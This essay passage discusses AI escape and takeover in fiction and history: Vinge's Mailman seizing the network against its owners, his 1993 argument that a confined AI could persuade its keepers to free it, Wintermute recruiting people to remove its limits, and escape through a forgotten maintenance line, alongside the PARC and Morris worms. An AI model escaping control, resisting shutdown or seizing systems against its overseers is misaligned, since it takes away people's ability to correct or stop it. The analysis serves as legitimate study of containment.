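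Skilled users enter the network through a Portal, a set of five electrodes on the scalp, and see it as a landscape of swamps, castles and monsters called the Other Plane. This is an early version of cyberspace, a network pictured as a place people can move through. Stepping stones through a swamp represent the routines that lead from one information network to the next, and the fire creature guarding a castle is a program that checks visitors' identities. A Portal link carries only about 50,000 bits per second, the speed of an ARPANET line in the 1970s. Vinge explains that the user's imagination fills in the rest, much as a reader pictures a whole scene from a few dozen words.

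The hackers call themselves warlocks and hide their real names even from one another, because anyone who learns a warlock's name can blackmail him. Federal agents discover that Mr. Slippery, a member of a famous group called the Coven, is Roger Pollack, a novelist in Northern California. They threaten to take away his license to use a computer unless he helps them identify the Mailman.

The Mailman belongs to the Coven too, but the others know him only as a teleprinter in the corner of the castle's hall. Someone types a message, and between an hour and a week later the machine prints an answer of up to several thousand words.

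The government discovered the intrusion because a few offices in the Federal Screw Standards Commission still kept their main records on paper, and the computer's version didn't match. Investigators then found changes in the decision modules, the programs that by then allocated resources and suggested legislation. Checking against paper, which could also have exposed P-1, was possible only for the older departments' modules, and about thirty percent of those showed tampering.

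Pollack's ally in the Coven is Erythrina, its most powerful member apart from perhaps Robin Hood and the Mailman. She thinks that the delay is real and that the Mailman is at least half an hour away at the speed of light, probably in the asteroid belt. Her theory is that aliens have sent a small crew ahead to take over Earth's data systems before the rest arrive. The location is only just possible. Light travels 3.6 times the distance from the Earth to the Sun in half an hour, so the Mailman would have to be on an asteroid on the far side of the Sun. The two warlocks search years of transmissions from space probes and find no sign of him.

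### A forgotten copy

Erythrina explains the Mailman's real origin in the last pages, after its defeat. About ten years earlier, a team at the US National Security Agency (NSA) tried to automate computer security. They wrote a kernel, a small core program that was not very effective or aware by itself. They designed it to live inside larger systems and gradually become more powerful and aware, regardless of its operators' policies or mistakes. It ran slowly and used enormous amounts of storage. The managers saw a resemblance to Frankenstein, or at least a threat to their own power, and cancelled the project. Erythrina guesses that somebody left a copy in the system, where it started running and grew along with the network.

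The Mailman therefore has no escape scene. He didn't need to guess a password or find an unguarded telephone line, because his makers had never confined him and had already put the kernel in the sort of place where it was meant to run. Gregory Burgess at least ordered P-1 to destroy itself. The NSA's managers seem to have assumed that ending the project would also end the program, but cancelling a project only removes its staff and budget, and somebody still has to find and delete the copies. The oversight doesn't surprise Erythrina, since a weapons project she once worked on lost thousands of megabytes "between the cracks" of its databases.

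In her view the Mailman was only carrying out his design when he seized control of the network so that nobody, not even its owners, could harm it. This could happen without a programming error because the kernel was required to work independently of its operators. The NSA team had a sensible reason for that requirement, since a security program that any operator can switch off is no use against a dishonest operator or an intruder who has stolen an operator's password. But owners also act through operators, so a program that keeps working whatever the operators decide will keep working when the owners want it stopped.

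Vinge does not fully explain how protecting computers leads the Mailman to organize a coup in Venezuela. A plausible reason is that governments can shut networks down, so a program designed to protect a network has a reason to control governments. Erythrina suspects that the Mailman would eventually have revealed himself and used nuclear blackmail. Her account is persuasive, but she reconstructed it from the remains of the program and the records of the old project, and she has her own reasons for wanting Pollack to believe that the Mailman is gone.

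### Hours of processing for seconds of awareness

Personality simulators are common in the Other Plane, but they eventually become repetitive and give themselves away. Pollack argues that imitating behavior is the wrong way to make a person. He says a program that really was a person would need huge databases and could not keep up with a conversation on the processors of his day. Erythrina answers that the Mailman never tried to keep up, because he needed hours of processing for a few seconds of self-awareness.

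She puts his total at fifteen or twenty hours of human-type awareness, although his programs had been running for "several years." If several years means five, or about 43,800 hours, each hour of processing gave him an average of 1.2 to 1.6 seconds of awareness, which agrees with her description. The networks he ran on kept getting faster, so he was probably much slower at the beginning and somewhat quicker by the time the Coven met him.

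Most of the Mailman's work didn't need awareness. Ordinary programs watched the castle, altered records and attacked enemies within milliseconds, and simulators dealt with people. The best simulator was DON.MAC, originally a human warlock who liked to pretend that he was half machine. He was the first to join the Mailman, who promised to make him ruler of Venezuela. Erythrina watched DON.MAC for two thousand hours after the coup and never detected a living person. She concluded that the Mailman had learned the man's real name, killed him and built a simulator from his personality. DON.MAC was a good choice because he had always acted like a robot, so nobody would be alarmed if the simulator seemed a little mechanical.

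The Mailman hid the remaining delay by using a teleprinter. A face that froze for an hour mid-sentence would have given him away at once, but people are used to waiting for letters. The Coven first took him for an amateur with cheap equipment, the federal agents remarked that he might pass for one of their own employees at an ordinary terminal, and Erythrina placed him in the asteroid belt. They all attributed the delay to a slow machine or a long distance, and none of them considered that he might think slowly.

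The Mailman also seems not to have composed his own letters, at least not as a human would. A week of processing gave him about four minutes of awareness, and nobody can write several thousand words in four minutes. He could have decided what to say in that time and left the wording to an ordinary program.

### Taking away the processors

Pollack persuades the agents to lend him and Erythrina the government's access to its own computers, which they enter through an old ARPANET connection in Maryland. They soon go further than the agents intended, taking processors from several hundred people, whose terminals automatically switch to other machines, then from the main network between Honolulu and Oxford, and then from Europe, Asia and the US military. At first the flood of data nearly destroys them. They survive by using the captured computers to think as well as to watch, so their minds now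 run partly on other people's machines. By the end they are doing everything the government feared the Mailman would do.

DON.MAC fights back with the military computers it controls. It aims an orbiting laser at Pollack's house and cuts the power and communications to Erythrina's part of Providence, Rhode Island. She has to tell Pollack her real name and address so he can point a military antenna at her building and reconnect her.

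Deleting DON.MAC doesn't work at first, because it has hidden copies of itself in many places and another starts whenever the warlocks erase the one that is running. The warlocks therefore take away its hosts by cutting it off from the satellites and then from most of the land lines, until it has only a single military network between Washington and Denver. A stored copy can't run without a processor, and eventually no new copy takes over. Creeper could return to a machine that Reaper had just cleared, but DON.MAC can't, because Pollack and Erythrina hold every connected computer at once.

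While cleaning up, they find hundreds of trillions of bytes of program deep in the military network. They can't make sense of it, so they overwrite it with random data. The program was the Mailman, and Pollack doesn't learn until months later that they killed him. The Mailman would hardly have noticed, because he would have been aware for less than half a second during what DON.MAC calls the last thousand seconds of the battle.

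The program was also too big to escape. At two hundred trillion bytes, it was more than 30,000 times the size of the memory that P-1 controlled, and sending it at a billion bits per second would have taken over eighteen days. Its kernel was small enough to hide almost anywhere, but would have needed years to grow into a mind again.

The fight against the program takes up nearly all of the world's connected computing power, so telephone and video services freeze and almost a billion people are left with blank screens. Missiles explode in their silos. Ten weeks later the world is in an economic depression, which the government blames on programming errors and vandals. Brunner's Haflinger counted on nobody daring to shut the network down, but in Vinge's story it does go down, without the consent of the people who lose their jobs.

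Removal is still incomplete. Erythrina is sure that copies of the kernel remain here and there, "like little cancers in the System," but thinks she and Pollack can deal with them one at a time. That seems reasonable if someone is always looking, since a young kernel isn't very capable. But the government has only two people who can look. It forbids them to meet on the network so that it can use either against the other, and it doesn't know that one of them is running her own kernel.

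### Erythrina's second self

The Slimey Limey, another member of the Coven, notices faint signs of something like the Mailman and thinks its style resembles Erythrina's. Pollack travels to Providence with a gun. He finds Debby Charteris, an old woman who started as a keypunch operator and later designed control programs for missile defense. She has had one stroke and expects another. On the network she already uses a program that backs up the last thirty seconds and reloads her short-term memory when her attention slips. If she drifts off for longer, it can act for her for a few seconds.

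After the battle, while Pollack was giving up his borrowed powers, she studied what was left of the Mailman and worked out how to make the kernel accept any personality. Now she transfers a little more of herself to it every time she goes online. When her body dies, she expects to live on in the network. Until she can design faster processors, she expects to be as slow as the Mailman was.

This is a very gradual upload, the transfer of a human mind into a computer. Films about uploads usually have a single scene in which the mind leaves the body. Charteris already depends on software to remember and pay attention, so it would be hard to name the day the program becomes her. Vinge doesn't say how much of the kernel's old purpose survives. If she has replaced only its personality, the kernel might still protect the network from its owners.

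The government is secretly listening to the meeting, but Charteris replaces what it hears with harmless, tearful small talk. She tells Pollack that he could probably still stop her, and he decides to leave her alone. He cannot check how she will behave in a hundred years, so he has to rely on having known her for a year and having once seen her give up control of the world.

### Minsky's afterword

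Marvin Minsky, who directed the artificial intelligence laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote an afterword for the 1984 edition. Much of it concerns the human mind. He argues that people control their own thoughts roughly as the warlocks control computers, by using simple symbols for machinery they don't understand. He also predicts that programmers will stop spelling out every step and instead describe what they want, and large programs will write the code.

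Minsky thought this would be useful and dangerous. A servant who is left to choose the means may misunderstand the goal, as in the story of the sorcerer's apprentice. The "ultimate risk" would come when people built goal-seeking programs that used learning and self-modification to make themselves more and more powerful. People would be tempted to build them partly to avoid working out what they really wanted. A tiny accident in the design of such powerful machines could make them put their own goals ahead of ours.

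Minsky counted the Mailman among the machines with "motives of its very own," and Abbate likewise describes him as a program run amok. The kernel does make itself more powerful, as Minsky feared, but Erythrina's account doesn't suggest that it acquired new motives. The NSA asked for a guardian that would ignore its operators, and it got one. Minsky's warning about the choice of means fits this case better, and he listed it first in a variant of the afterword, *"Society of Mind" version of epilogue to Vernor Vinge's novel, "True Names"* (1984). Careful testing might catch an error that gives a program its own motives, but testing the kernel against its specification would have shown that it worked.

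Minsky also asked whether Charteris's copy would be a genuine extension of her or just an artificial person who resembled her. He thought life as a program could feel much like ordinary life, because human minds are already processes running inside machines. That may be true, but it would be equally true of a copy that wasn't her, so it doesn't answer his question.

### What computer scientists took from the novella

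Abbate, a historian of computing, found the novella's influence in several fields. Daniel Hillis, who designed a parallel supercomputer, recommended it in 1992 to anyone who wanted to imagine virtual worlds. The designers of Habitat, an online world that Lucasfilm Games created in 1985, named it as an inspiration and put its author's face on Habitat's currency. Mark Pesce, who helped create a standard for three-dimensional graphics on the web, wrote that he was one of several people who had devoted their careers to realizing the vision in *True Names*. The Cypherpunks, whose mailing list promoted encryption and anonymity and whose central members included Tim May, encouraged new members to read the novella.

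Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Pesce's and May's tributes appeared in a 2001 anthology built around *True Names*, which naturally attracted admirers. Abbate also notes that Hillis never says the story inspired his machine. The evidence from Habitat is stronger, because its designers built something closely resembling the Other Plane.

Almost all of these readers were interested in the place and its inhabitants, and wanted to build a shared world where people could choose their appearance and hide their names. Minsky was unusual in focusing so much on the Mailman. Writing in about 2009, Abbate thought that autonomous, self-aware programs were the only technology in the story that seemed nowhere near being achieved, and that few people feared an attack by one. Programs that work for hours without supervision have since become common, though people still disagree about whether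 any of them is aware.

### The fast prisoner of 1993

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, an essay for a NASA-sponsored symposium, Vinge (1993) predicted that people would create greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years and that the human era would end soon afterward. The engineer Eric Drexler had argued that people could keep such machines physically confined or bind them with rules, examine their results and use them safely. Vinge replied that confinement was "intrinsically impractical."

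Vinge asked readers to imagine being locked in their own house, with only a limited data connection to masters who think a million times more slowly. He was sure that within a few years the prisoner could come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set the prisoner free. At that ratio, a year of the prisoner's thinking takes about 32 seconds of the masters' time, and ten years takes a little over five minutes. The Mailman, by contrast, had three or four hours of awareness in a calendar year.

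The two machines are dangerous for different reasons. The Mailman could be slow because nobody was looking for him and ordinary programs handled anything urgent. Routine housekeeping, such as listing the kernel's copies or making more frequent comparisons with paper records, might have stopped him. The prisoner of 1993 has attentive keepers who know exactly where it is, and it gets out by persuading them. It uses the link they installed to benefit from its advice. Removing that link would make the prison safer but leave little reason to keep the prisoner.

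In the same essay, Vinge called a human-equivalent mind on weak hardware a "far-fetched possibility" and cited *True Names* as his example. He had come to expect so many false starts with the software that, by the time somebody got it right, computers would be substantially more powerful than the brain and the first aware machine would probably be fast. Programmers get something like the Mailman if they discover how to make a mind before they have adequate hardware, and the prisoner if the hardware comes first.

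The thought experiment has a weakness, because thinking faster gives the prisoner little new information. If a master takes one minute to answer a question, the prisoner waits almost two years. It can prepare thousands of arguments in that time, but it can test them only at the masters' pace. The masters can also take a month to examine each piece of advice, or refuse to act on any they don't understand. A clever prisoner might still win, since a single mistake by the masters could be enough. But the essay asserts this outcome without showing how the advice would work.

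Vinge wrote that rules strict enough to make a machine safe would also make it less capable, and that people competing with one another would prefer the more dangerous version. This argument doesn't depend on the machine's speed. He thought competition would also defeat laws against building such machines, since they would only ensure that somebody else built them first. In *True Names*, the NSA's managers cancelled their program because it frightened them, but by 1993 Vinge no longer expected that kind of caution to last.

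## Real worms, 1978 to 1988

Around the time Vinge was writing *True Names*, John Shoch and Jon Hupp ran self-copying programs on the office computers at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center (PARC). They wanted the programs to do useful work, and the computers' users knew about them. In 1988 a student, Robert Morris, released a worm on the internet without asking anyone, and thousands of machines slowed down or crashed.

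### Idle computers at Xerox

At PARC, a local network called Ethernet linked more than 100 Altos, early personal computers that Xerox built largely for its own researchers. *Worms and Distributed Computations* (Cox, 2008) explains that an Alto had memory for only one program at a time, so people tended to close their work before going home. At night many of the machines only tested their own memory. *The "Worm" Programs* (Shoch and Hupp, 1982) describes the Altos as one computer with 100 processors and nothing to run.

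A PARC worm consisted of segments, one on each machine, and every segment kept a list of the others. The segments exchanged status reports at intervals. If one sent no report for too long, the others removed it from their lists and one of them searched for a replacement. It went through the network addresses in order and sent each machine a short message to check whether it was free. Free machines ran a memory test that included a routine to reply that they were. The segment then signaled the free machine to restart over the network and sent it a copy of itself to load.

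The worm could not seize an Alto that somebody was using, because the designers had provided no way to restart one from outside unless the machine was set to allow it. A user who wanted a machine back restarted it, and the worm moved elsewhere. Shoch and Hupp also left out code for writing to disks, in case someone had gone home with a disk still in the drive.

Most worms had only three or four segments. Each segment reported to every other one, so a worm of four needed 12 messages per round and a worm of 100 would have needed 9,900. For larger jobs, Shoch and Hupp used several small worms together.

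The simplest worm did nothing but keep itself running. Another put a cartoon of the day on people's screens. A third was an alarm clock that rang the user's telephone at the right time. It stored its list of wake-up calls in every segment so that one crash wouldn't erase the list. The largest job tested the Ethernet connections between as many as 120 machines.

### The runaway worm

One night Shoch and Hupp left a small worm running as a test. In the morning they found that dozens of Altos had crashed. Whenever someone restarted one, it ran the memory test for a moment, received a copy of the worm and crashed again. They never established the cause, but guessed that a copy had been corrupted in transit and was crashing each new host before it could join the worm, which left the worm short of a segment and still searching for another machine. Nobody could tell which machines were sending out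 the copies, and some of the Altos were in locked rooms.

Shoch and Hupp had vaguely worried about something like this and had built in an emergency stop. They sent a special message over the network to shut down every segment, and it worked. About 100 crashed computers remained around the building.

Gregory Burgess could not get P-1 to obey this same order. It worked at PARC because the damage had spared the code that recognized the message. If the damage had hit that code instead, Shoch and Hupp would have had to search for the running copies on foot and wait for someone to unlock the doors.

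A worm could also grow too large even when its code was undamaged. If a worm had two segments at opposite ends of a cable and somebody disconnected the middle, each segment would stop receiving messages from the other, treat it as lost and start a replacement on another machine. Once the cable was reconnected, the worm would occupy four machines. To deal with such cases, Shoch and Hupp had segments exchange more information and wrote a "worm watcher", a separate program that could shrink or stop a worm that grew past a set limit. After the test period the worms ran without trouble, one of them for more than a month.

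### How much came from Brunner

Shoch and Hupp open their paper with a speech from *The Shockwave Rider* in which Haflinger talks about his masterpiece, and they begin their section on control with a second quotation from the novel. They call an all-powerful tapeworm "quite beyond our current capabilities" but find the basic model provocative. They also recommend *The Adolescence of P-1* to readers who like both science fiction and programs that run on many machines.

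Brunner's novel probably didn't start the research. Shoch and Hupp write in their acknowledgments that it grew out of attempts to coordinate measurements of Ethernet's performance, and that a colleague, S. Weyer, pointed out Brunner's relevance when they first experimented with moving programs. They list Creeper and other ARPANET programs as technical forerunners. In the mailing-list discussion at SPC, Lawrence Stewart thought he might have been the one who mentioned Brunner, and remembered talking with the novelist when he later visited PARC.

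Brunner certainly supplied the name. His tapeworm, like the real worm, replaces a missing segment with a copy from another machine, so he may have supplied some of the design too, if Weyer or Stewart mentioned the novel early enough.

In October 1981, the Christian Science Monitor column "The worm that invades computers" began with the publicity for *Bugs*, a forthcoming novel by Theodore Roszak in which an infestation of the world's computers brings society to a halt. It then presented the PARC worm as doing essentially what Roszak had in mind. The column wrongly said that the worm destroyed whatever programs other computers were running. The worm looked for idle machines, and the only program it displaced was the memory test. The column correctly reported that the worm ran on only one kind of computer and was unlikely to escape. But it gave much more space to the one night the worm malfunctioned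 than to its useful jobs, presumably because the malfunction resembled the novel.

### The Morris worm

On the evening of November 2, 1988, Robert Morris, a 23-year-old graduate student at Cornell, released a worm from a terminal there through a computer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), according to Markoff (1988), in *The Computer Jam*. His father was chief scientist at the National Computer Security Center, part of the NSA. The internet then connected about 60,000 computers. The worm broke into computers through flaws in standard network programs and by guessing weak passwords, which Metcalfe had complained about fifteen years earlier. People at Stanford discovered it around 9 p.m. At 2:38 the next morning, a Berkeley programmer wrote to a mailing list, "We are under attack."

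Friends of Morris told Markoff that he had meant the worm to copy itself quietly and hide, just to prove it could be done. Spafford (1991), in *The Internet Worm Incident*, would not guess at the motive. He found that the code had no instructions for destroying data, but also none for stopping the worm's spread.

The worm was easy to notice because it kept reinfecting the same machines. When two copies met on one computer, one of them was supposed to quit. Morris apparently expected defenders to exploit this by imitating a copy, so he made a fraction of the copies skip the check and run indefinitely. Markoff gives the fraction as one in ten, while Spafford, who had studied the decompiled program, gives one in seven.

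A computer at the University of Chicago recorded more than 225 attempts from Cornell machines alone between midnight and 7:30 a.m. If all of them had succeeded, about 32 permanent copies would have been competing for its processor. At the University of Utah, the number of programs waiting to run on one machine reached about 100, when fewer than ten was normal.

Markoff wrote that Morris should have chosen one in 1,000 or even one in 10,000. That would have helped, but perhaps not enough. Eichin and Rochlis (1989) found in *With Microscope and Tweezers* that the check often failed, especially on a slow or busy machine, and that a copy due to quit kept working for a while first. Extra copies slowed the computer, which made the check fail more often.

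### Six thousand machines?

People usually say that the worm infected 6,000 computers. An Associated Press story in the discussion at SPC shows that newspapers had this number by November 5. The General Accounting Office's *Computer Security* (1989) qualifies the number with "reportedly" and "up to." The technology site Make Tech Easier traces it to MIT, where someone estimated that the worm had infected a tenth of the university's machines. Applying that share to 60,000 computers gives 6,000.

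MIT, like any single site, was a poor sample. The worm could run only on two kinds of computer, Sun 3s and VAXes, using versions of the Unix operating system derived from Berkeley's. At the research institute SRI, it infected between a third and a half of the more than 120 machines in one center. At the University of Pennsylvania, it made 210 attempts in twelve hours and infected nothing, because none of the machines it attacked were vulnerable. Spafford estimated that it infected less than 5 percent of the network, or fewer than 3,000 computers, but he doesn't show how he arrived at that. The total was probably in the low thousands.

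### Getting rid of it

Programmers at Berkeley and MIT captured copies during the night and began taking them apart. By 5 a.m. the Berkeley group had worked out a provisional way to slow the spread, but it had to send the instructions over the network that the worm was jamming. Many sites had disconnected themselves or shut down their mail, which blocked the instructions as well as new copies of the worm. Eichin and Rochlis found that some important messages arrived up to twenty hours late. Morris had telephoned a friend at Harvard, Andy Sudduth, who posted an anonymous warning with three steps for stopping the worm, but the warning took more than a day to get through.

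Cleaning one machine did little good while its neighbors were infected. At the University of California, San Diego, staff realized at 3 a.m. that copies of the worm survived on two or three campus computers they didn't control. The Los Angeles Times article *Containing Computer Virus* describes how they cut the campus off from other networks for six hours that morning while they removed the worm and protected the machines against its return.

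GAO found that most sites were clean after two days and that the worm had done no permanent damage, though it had used a great deal of computing and staff time. By November 8 traffic was nearly normal. But some sites were still disconnected three weeks later because their staff doubted the sites' security, and monitoring equipment recorded infection attempts from leftover copies until early December.

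A grand jury indicted Morris in July 1989 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, which GAO had just described as untried in such cases. A jury convicted him early in 1990. Prosecutors asked for the maximum of five years in prison and a $250,000 fine (Roanoke Times, 1990). The judge gave him three years of probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050. Morris appealed and lost (Spafford, 1994).

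### Had Morris read *The Shockwave Rider*?

Three days after the worm's release, Morris's mother, Anne, told the Associated Press that her son had read the novel in his teens and that it first raised questions in his mind about computer viruses. The Los Angeles Times carried her remarks in *FBI Seeks Talk With Computer Virus Suspect*. Saffo (1989), in *Consensual Realities in Cyberspace*, quotes a later, stronger version from the same newspaper, in which she called the book her son's "primer" on viruses and one of the most tattered in his room. Both versions rely on her account alone. She had no obvious reason to invent the story, but she was describing what interested him as a teenager and could not say where he got his design.

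Morris had other sources. His father had experimented with self-copying programs at Bell Laboratories in the early 1960s, when researchers still treated them as a game, according to Time's *The Kid Put Us Out of Action*. Morris later interned for a summer at DEC, which made the VAX. In the discussion at SPC, Paul Winalski recalled accidentally bringing down DEC's internal network of about 100 machines with a worm in 1980, and said that a project leader told Morris about it.

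The design isn't evidence of Brunner's influence either. Haflinger's last tapeworm and the PARC worms had segments on different machines, but each copy of Morris's program was complete and worked alone. Eichin and Rochlis refused to call it a worm partly because it had no segments. It was closer to Benford's VIRUS, but nobody has suggested that Morris had read about that program. Brunner's novel may well have interested Morris in self-spreading programs, but he could have written this one without it.

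Fiction had a clearer effect on how other people saw the incident. Saffo met a junior high school student who kept a dog-eared copy of *The Shockwave Rider* and had taped a picture of Morris next to his computer. Another person told Saffo that viruses were appealing as a way to leave an active alter ego on a system after logging out. Debby Charteris does something similar, on a larger scale, at the end of *True Names*.

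### Compared with P-1 and the Mailman

The real worms were tiny. Morris's began each infection by sending 99 lines of code, which then fetched the rest. Programs of that size spread much faster than a program as large as P-1 or the Mailman could, but they were too small to contain a mind and couldn't develop one. P-1 learned from its failed break-ins, whereas Morris's worm erased its list of immune machines after twelve hours and could then try them again.

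Ryan was right to give P-1 a country full of IBM 360s, because the real worms depended on particular kinds of computer. The PARC worms ran only on Altos, and Morris's ran only on two makes of computer with closely related software. Vinge's Mailman, by contrast, seems to run on anything connected to the network. Uniform machines also helped the defenders, because one group could write a repair that worked at hundreds of sites. Spafford opposed making software deliberately incompatible to prevent another worm, because he thought it would leave fewer people able to help and wouldn't stop a determined attacker.

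P-1 and the Mailman last for years because almost nobody notices them. The PARC worm and Morris's worm got out of control because of mistakes, which also exposed them by crashing their hosts. Benford understood the problem in 1970, when he made VIRUS run only in short bursts. The quick removal of Morris's worm in 1988 is therefore weak evidence that a better-made worm would also have been removed within days.

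The novelists had foreseen most of the difficulties of removing a worm. Administrators at Purdue University patched their machines and, like Sapiro's customers, found them infected again. The patch had closed only one of the worm's ways in. Disconnecting from the network also hurt the sites that did it, as Brunner had expected. Unlike Sapiro, the programmers of 1988 gave their cure away to anyone they could reach.

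Ryan came closest to the real events in describing how an author loses control of his program. Gregory has a destruct routine to try, whereas Morris had written no command to stop his worm. Morris left his terminal for an hour after releasing it, and it was already jamming the network when he came back.

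## The Lawnmower Man (1992): a human mind in the telephone network

William Gibson published *Neuromancer* (1984), the novel that made "cyberspace" a common word, four years before Morris released his worm. Wintermute, the AI in the novel, recruits people to remove the limits its builders put on it, rather than sending out copies of itself.

Wintermute belongs to the Tessier-Ashpools, a rich family with a villa in orbit, and runs on a mainframe in Switzerland. The law forbids it to become more intelligent, and a special police force, the Turing Registry, erases any AI that tries. Its hardware also restrains it. One character says that every AI has "an electromagnetic shotgun wired to its forehead." The family designed Wintermute as half of a larger mind and gave it a need to merge with the other half, called Neuromancer. But it cannot know the password for the merger, which someone has to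 speak at a terminal in the villa while a hacker breaks through Neuromancer's defenses.

Wintermute can already act almost anywhere. To talk to the hacker Case, it rings a payphone in a hotel lobby. He hangs up and walks away, and every phone in the row rings once as he passes. Wintermute has also turned a shattered soldier into its obedient agent, who hires Case and has him poisoned so that he'll finish the job. The team eventually pressures one of the Tessier-Ashpools into saying the password. Unlike the confined AI Vinge described in 1993, which would have to persuade its keepers to release it, Wintermute does nearly everything through outsiders and needs only that one word from an owner.

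Afterwards the merged mind tells Case that it is now the whole matrix, the novel's name for the network. Gibson doesn't explain which computers the mind runs on, who pays for them or what the Turing Registry could do about it.

### From copying to travel

Case enters the network through electrodes and sees the world's data as glowing shapes in a dark space. Security programs look like walls, which he gets through by steering another program into them. Vinge had given his network a landscape three years earlier, but his characters are always counting the processors and bytes behind it. Gibson mostly leaves these out. He wrote in 2004 that the book probably owed much of its long life to "my almost perfect ignorance of the technology."

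Picturing a network as a landscape does little harm when the visitors are human, since their bodies stay in a chair and they only seem to travel. It is misleading for a program, which travels only as a copy. Readers can overlook the original left behind and the computer at the other end, which must have room for the copy and be able to run it. An author can then present escape as finding a gap in a wall, without describing the computer that receives the program.

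In *The Lawnmower Man*, a mind that enters the network no longer exists outside it, whereas in William Gibson's *Neuromancer*, minds in computers can be copied. Case works with the Dixie Flatline, a recording of a dead hacker's personality, which asks him to erase it when the job is over. It is apparently erased, but Case later hears its laugh in cyberspace. He also sees a duplicate of himself there in the distance, while the original Case is still sitting at his console.

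### Cyber God

Brett Leonard, the film's director, says in *The oral history of The Lawnmower Man* that the idea came to him when Jaron Lanier put a virtual-reality headset on him. Lanier's company, VPL Research, made some of the first commercial virtual-reality equipment. Leonard recalls this happening at Cyberthon, an all-night technology event, and thinks it was in 1989. Cyberthon took place in October 1990, so he has probably misremembered either the year or the occasion.

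Accounts of the film's origin differ. TCM's *The Lawnmower Man* traces it to *Cyber God*, a screenplay that Leonard had written with his wife, the producer Gimel Everett. In Leonard's version, two producers sent him a proposal about a man who ground up women to make fertilizer, and he suggested virtual reality instead. The accounts could both be true if he had already written *Cyber God* when the producers approached him. The producers owned the rights to a Stephen King story, from which the film took its title and a murder by lawnmower. King went to court to have his name removed.

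The producers didn't understand the finished script, so Leonard and Everett made them a 20-minute educational video about virtual reality. The technology was still crude. The production designer, Alex McDowell, saw a NASA system that showed a palm tree, sea and sand in flat colors, though he found the sense of depth remarkable. The film uses VPL's headset and motion-tracking DataSuit as props.

### Jobe's escape

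Dr. Lawrence Angelo (Pierce Brosnan) works for Virtual Space Industries, where he uses drugs and virtual reality to increase intelligence. A secret government agency, the Shop, pays for the research because it wants soldiers. After a chimpanzee trained for war breaks out of the laboratory, Angelo changes the drugs to reduce aggression and tries them on Jobe Smith (Jeff Fahey), a gentle gardener with an intellectual disability. Jobe becomes brilliant and learns to read minds and move objects by thought. Angelo's superior then secretly replaces the new drugs with the original ones, and Jobe begins killing the people who have mistreated him.

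While he still has a body, Jobe tells Angelo that he will enter VSI's mainframe and spread from there into all the world's computer systems. According to Movie Mistakes' *The Lawnmower Man*, his "birth cry" will be every telephone on the planet ringing in unison.

Jobe goes to the laboratory, straps himself into the equipment and passes into the mainframe, leaving a withered body behind. Angelo connects to the mainframe and encrypts its links to the outside, which traps Jobe inside. He also sets bombs to destroy the building. Jobe tries one exit after another and finds them all closed. Angelo enters virtual reality to reason with Jobe, prepared to die there with him. Jobe overpowers Angelo and crucifies his digital figure.

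Then Jobe notices that Peter, a boy who used to be his friend, has come into the building, and he lets Angelo go to save the boy. Moments before the explosion, Jobe finds an open maintenance line and escapes through it. Later, Angelo is at home with Peter and Peter's mother when his telephone rings. Another rings, and then telephones ring all over the world.

Angelo's plan makes sense because Jobe moves without copying himself. While all of him is in one mainframe, destroying it would kill him. The military tried the same thing on P-1 at Pi-Delta and failed, probably because P-1 had left copies on its old hosts. If Jobe can send himself down a wire, he could also send a second copy or leave one on tape in another building before the bombs go off, but this doesn't seem to occur to him or to Angelo.

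The script describes what Jobe becomes as "pure energy," and *Hanging on the Telephone* (Martin, 1994) reads the whole film as a fantasy about energy flowing through new machines. It groups the film with Wes Craven's *Shocker* (1989), about an executed murderer who lives on as electricity. Jobe does behave like energy, which leaves one place when it moves to another, but a mind in a computer would be information, which can be sent elsewhere and still remain where it was.

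### Would encryption have held him?

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it, but the line stays open. An encrypted link carries as many bits as an ordinary one, so if Jobe went down it, he would arrive at the other end in scrambled form.

Changing an encryption key might still have stopped Jobe. If VSI and another company shared a key and Angelo changed it only at VSI's end, the other company's equipment would decrypt everything from VSI into nonsense and discard it. This would work only if a separate device on the line did the encryption. If the mainframe did it, the key would be in the mainframe's memory, where Jobe is, and he could read the key or turn the encryption off.

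Unplugging the network cables would have been simpler than encrypting the connections. In MoviePooper's summary of *The Lawnmower Man*, Angelo more or less does this when he "cuts the network connections" after reaching the laboratory. He had time to unplug the modems, since he was already going to walk through the building with bombs. This would have created an air gap only if he knew about every line. The plot depends on one he overlooked, which would have stayed open whether he encrypted the others or unplugged them.

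The forgotten line is the most realistic part of the escape. Computer makers often kept remote access to customers' machines so that engineers could diagnose faults without traveling. DEC offered its VAX computers with a port that a service center could reach by telephone, and VAXes came with an account named FIELD whose password was SERVICE until someone changed it. A company might easily leave such a line off its list of network links, because the manufacturer had arranged it and it was rarely used. The Morris worm got into many machines through a similar opening, a debugging mode that programmers had left on in a common mail program.

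Most maintenance lines were installed so that someone could dial in. To get out through one, Jobe would have to make the modem dial, which many modems could do, and reach a computer that would accept him. The manufacturer's service center would be a good choice because it would have lines to hundreds of other customers.

Jobe could not have sent all of himself out in time. A good modem of 1992 sent about 9,600 bits per second, so in five minutes it could have transmitted 360,000 characters, which would fit on one floppy disk. The human brain has roughly 100 trillion connections between its cells. If recording each took only one byte, Jobe would be half the size of the Mailman. Sending him would take about 2,600 years by modem, or 16 years over a leased digital trunk at 1.5 million bits per second.

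The people who made the film knew how slow the lines were. Mark Malmberg, whose company Xaos produced some of the effects, told Jones that all its computers together could store one gigabyte, which he said was huge. Sending images electronically between Xaos and a second effects company eight or ten blocks away would have taken days, so somebody ran over for the tape. Transferring one gigabyte at 9,600 bits per second takes more than nine and a half days.

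Vinge avoided this problem by giving the Mailman a small kernel that could grow again somewhere else. A kernel small enough to fit on a floppy disk could have left VSI in time, but it would have had to grow into Jobe from almost nothing, and it could hardly have held his memories of Peter.

### Every telephone in the world

Arthur C. Clarke had used the ringing telephones in a short story, "Dial F for Frankenstein," usually dated 1964, although History of Information's *Arthur C. Clarke Publishes "Dial F for Frankenstein"* gives 1961. The story opens at 0150 Greenwich Mean Time on December 1, 1975, when every telephone in the world starts to ring. People who answer hear only a strange noise. A reply in the forum thread *Help me find an old sci-fi short story* (merocet, 2006) quotes the opening sentence with the year 2005, so somebody must have updated the text.

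A group of telephone engineers works out what caused the ringing. Satellites have just joined the world's telephone systems into one network, which has more switches than a brain has nerve cells. The network has become conscious, and the ringing was its equivalent of a newborn baby's cry. Like a baby, it starts to play with whatever it can reach, including banks, transport and missiles. By the time the engineers think of switching off the satellites, it is too late.

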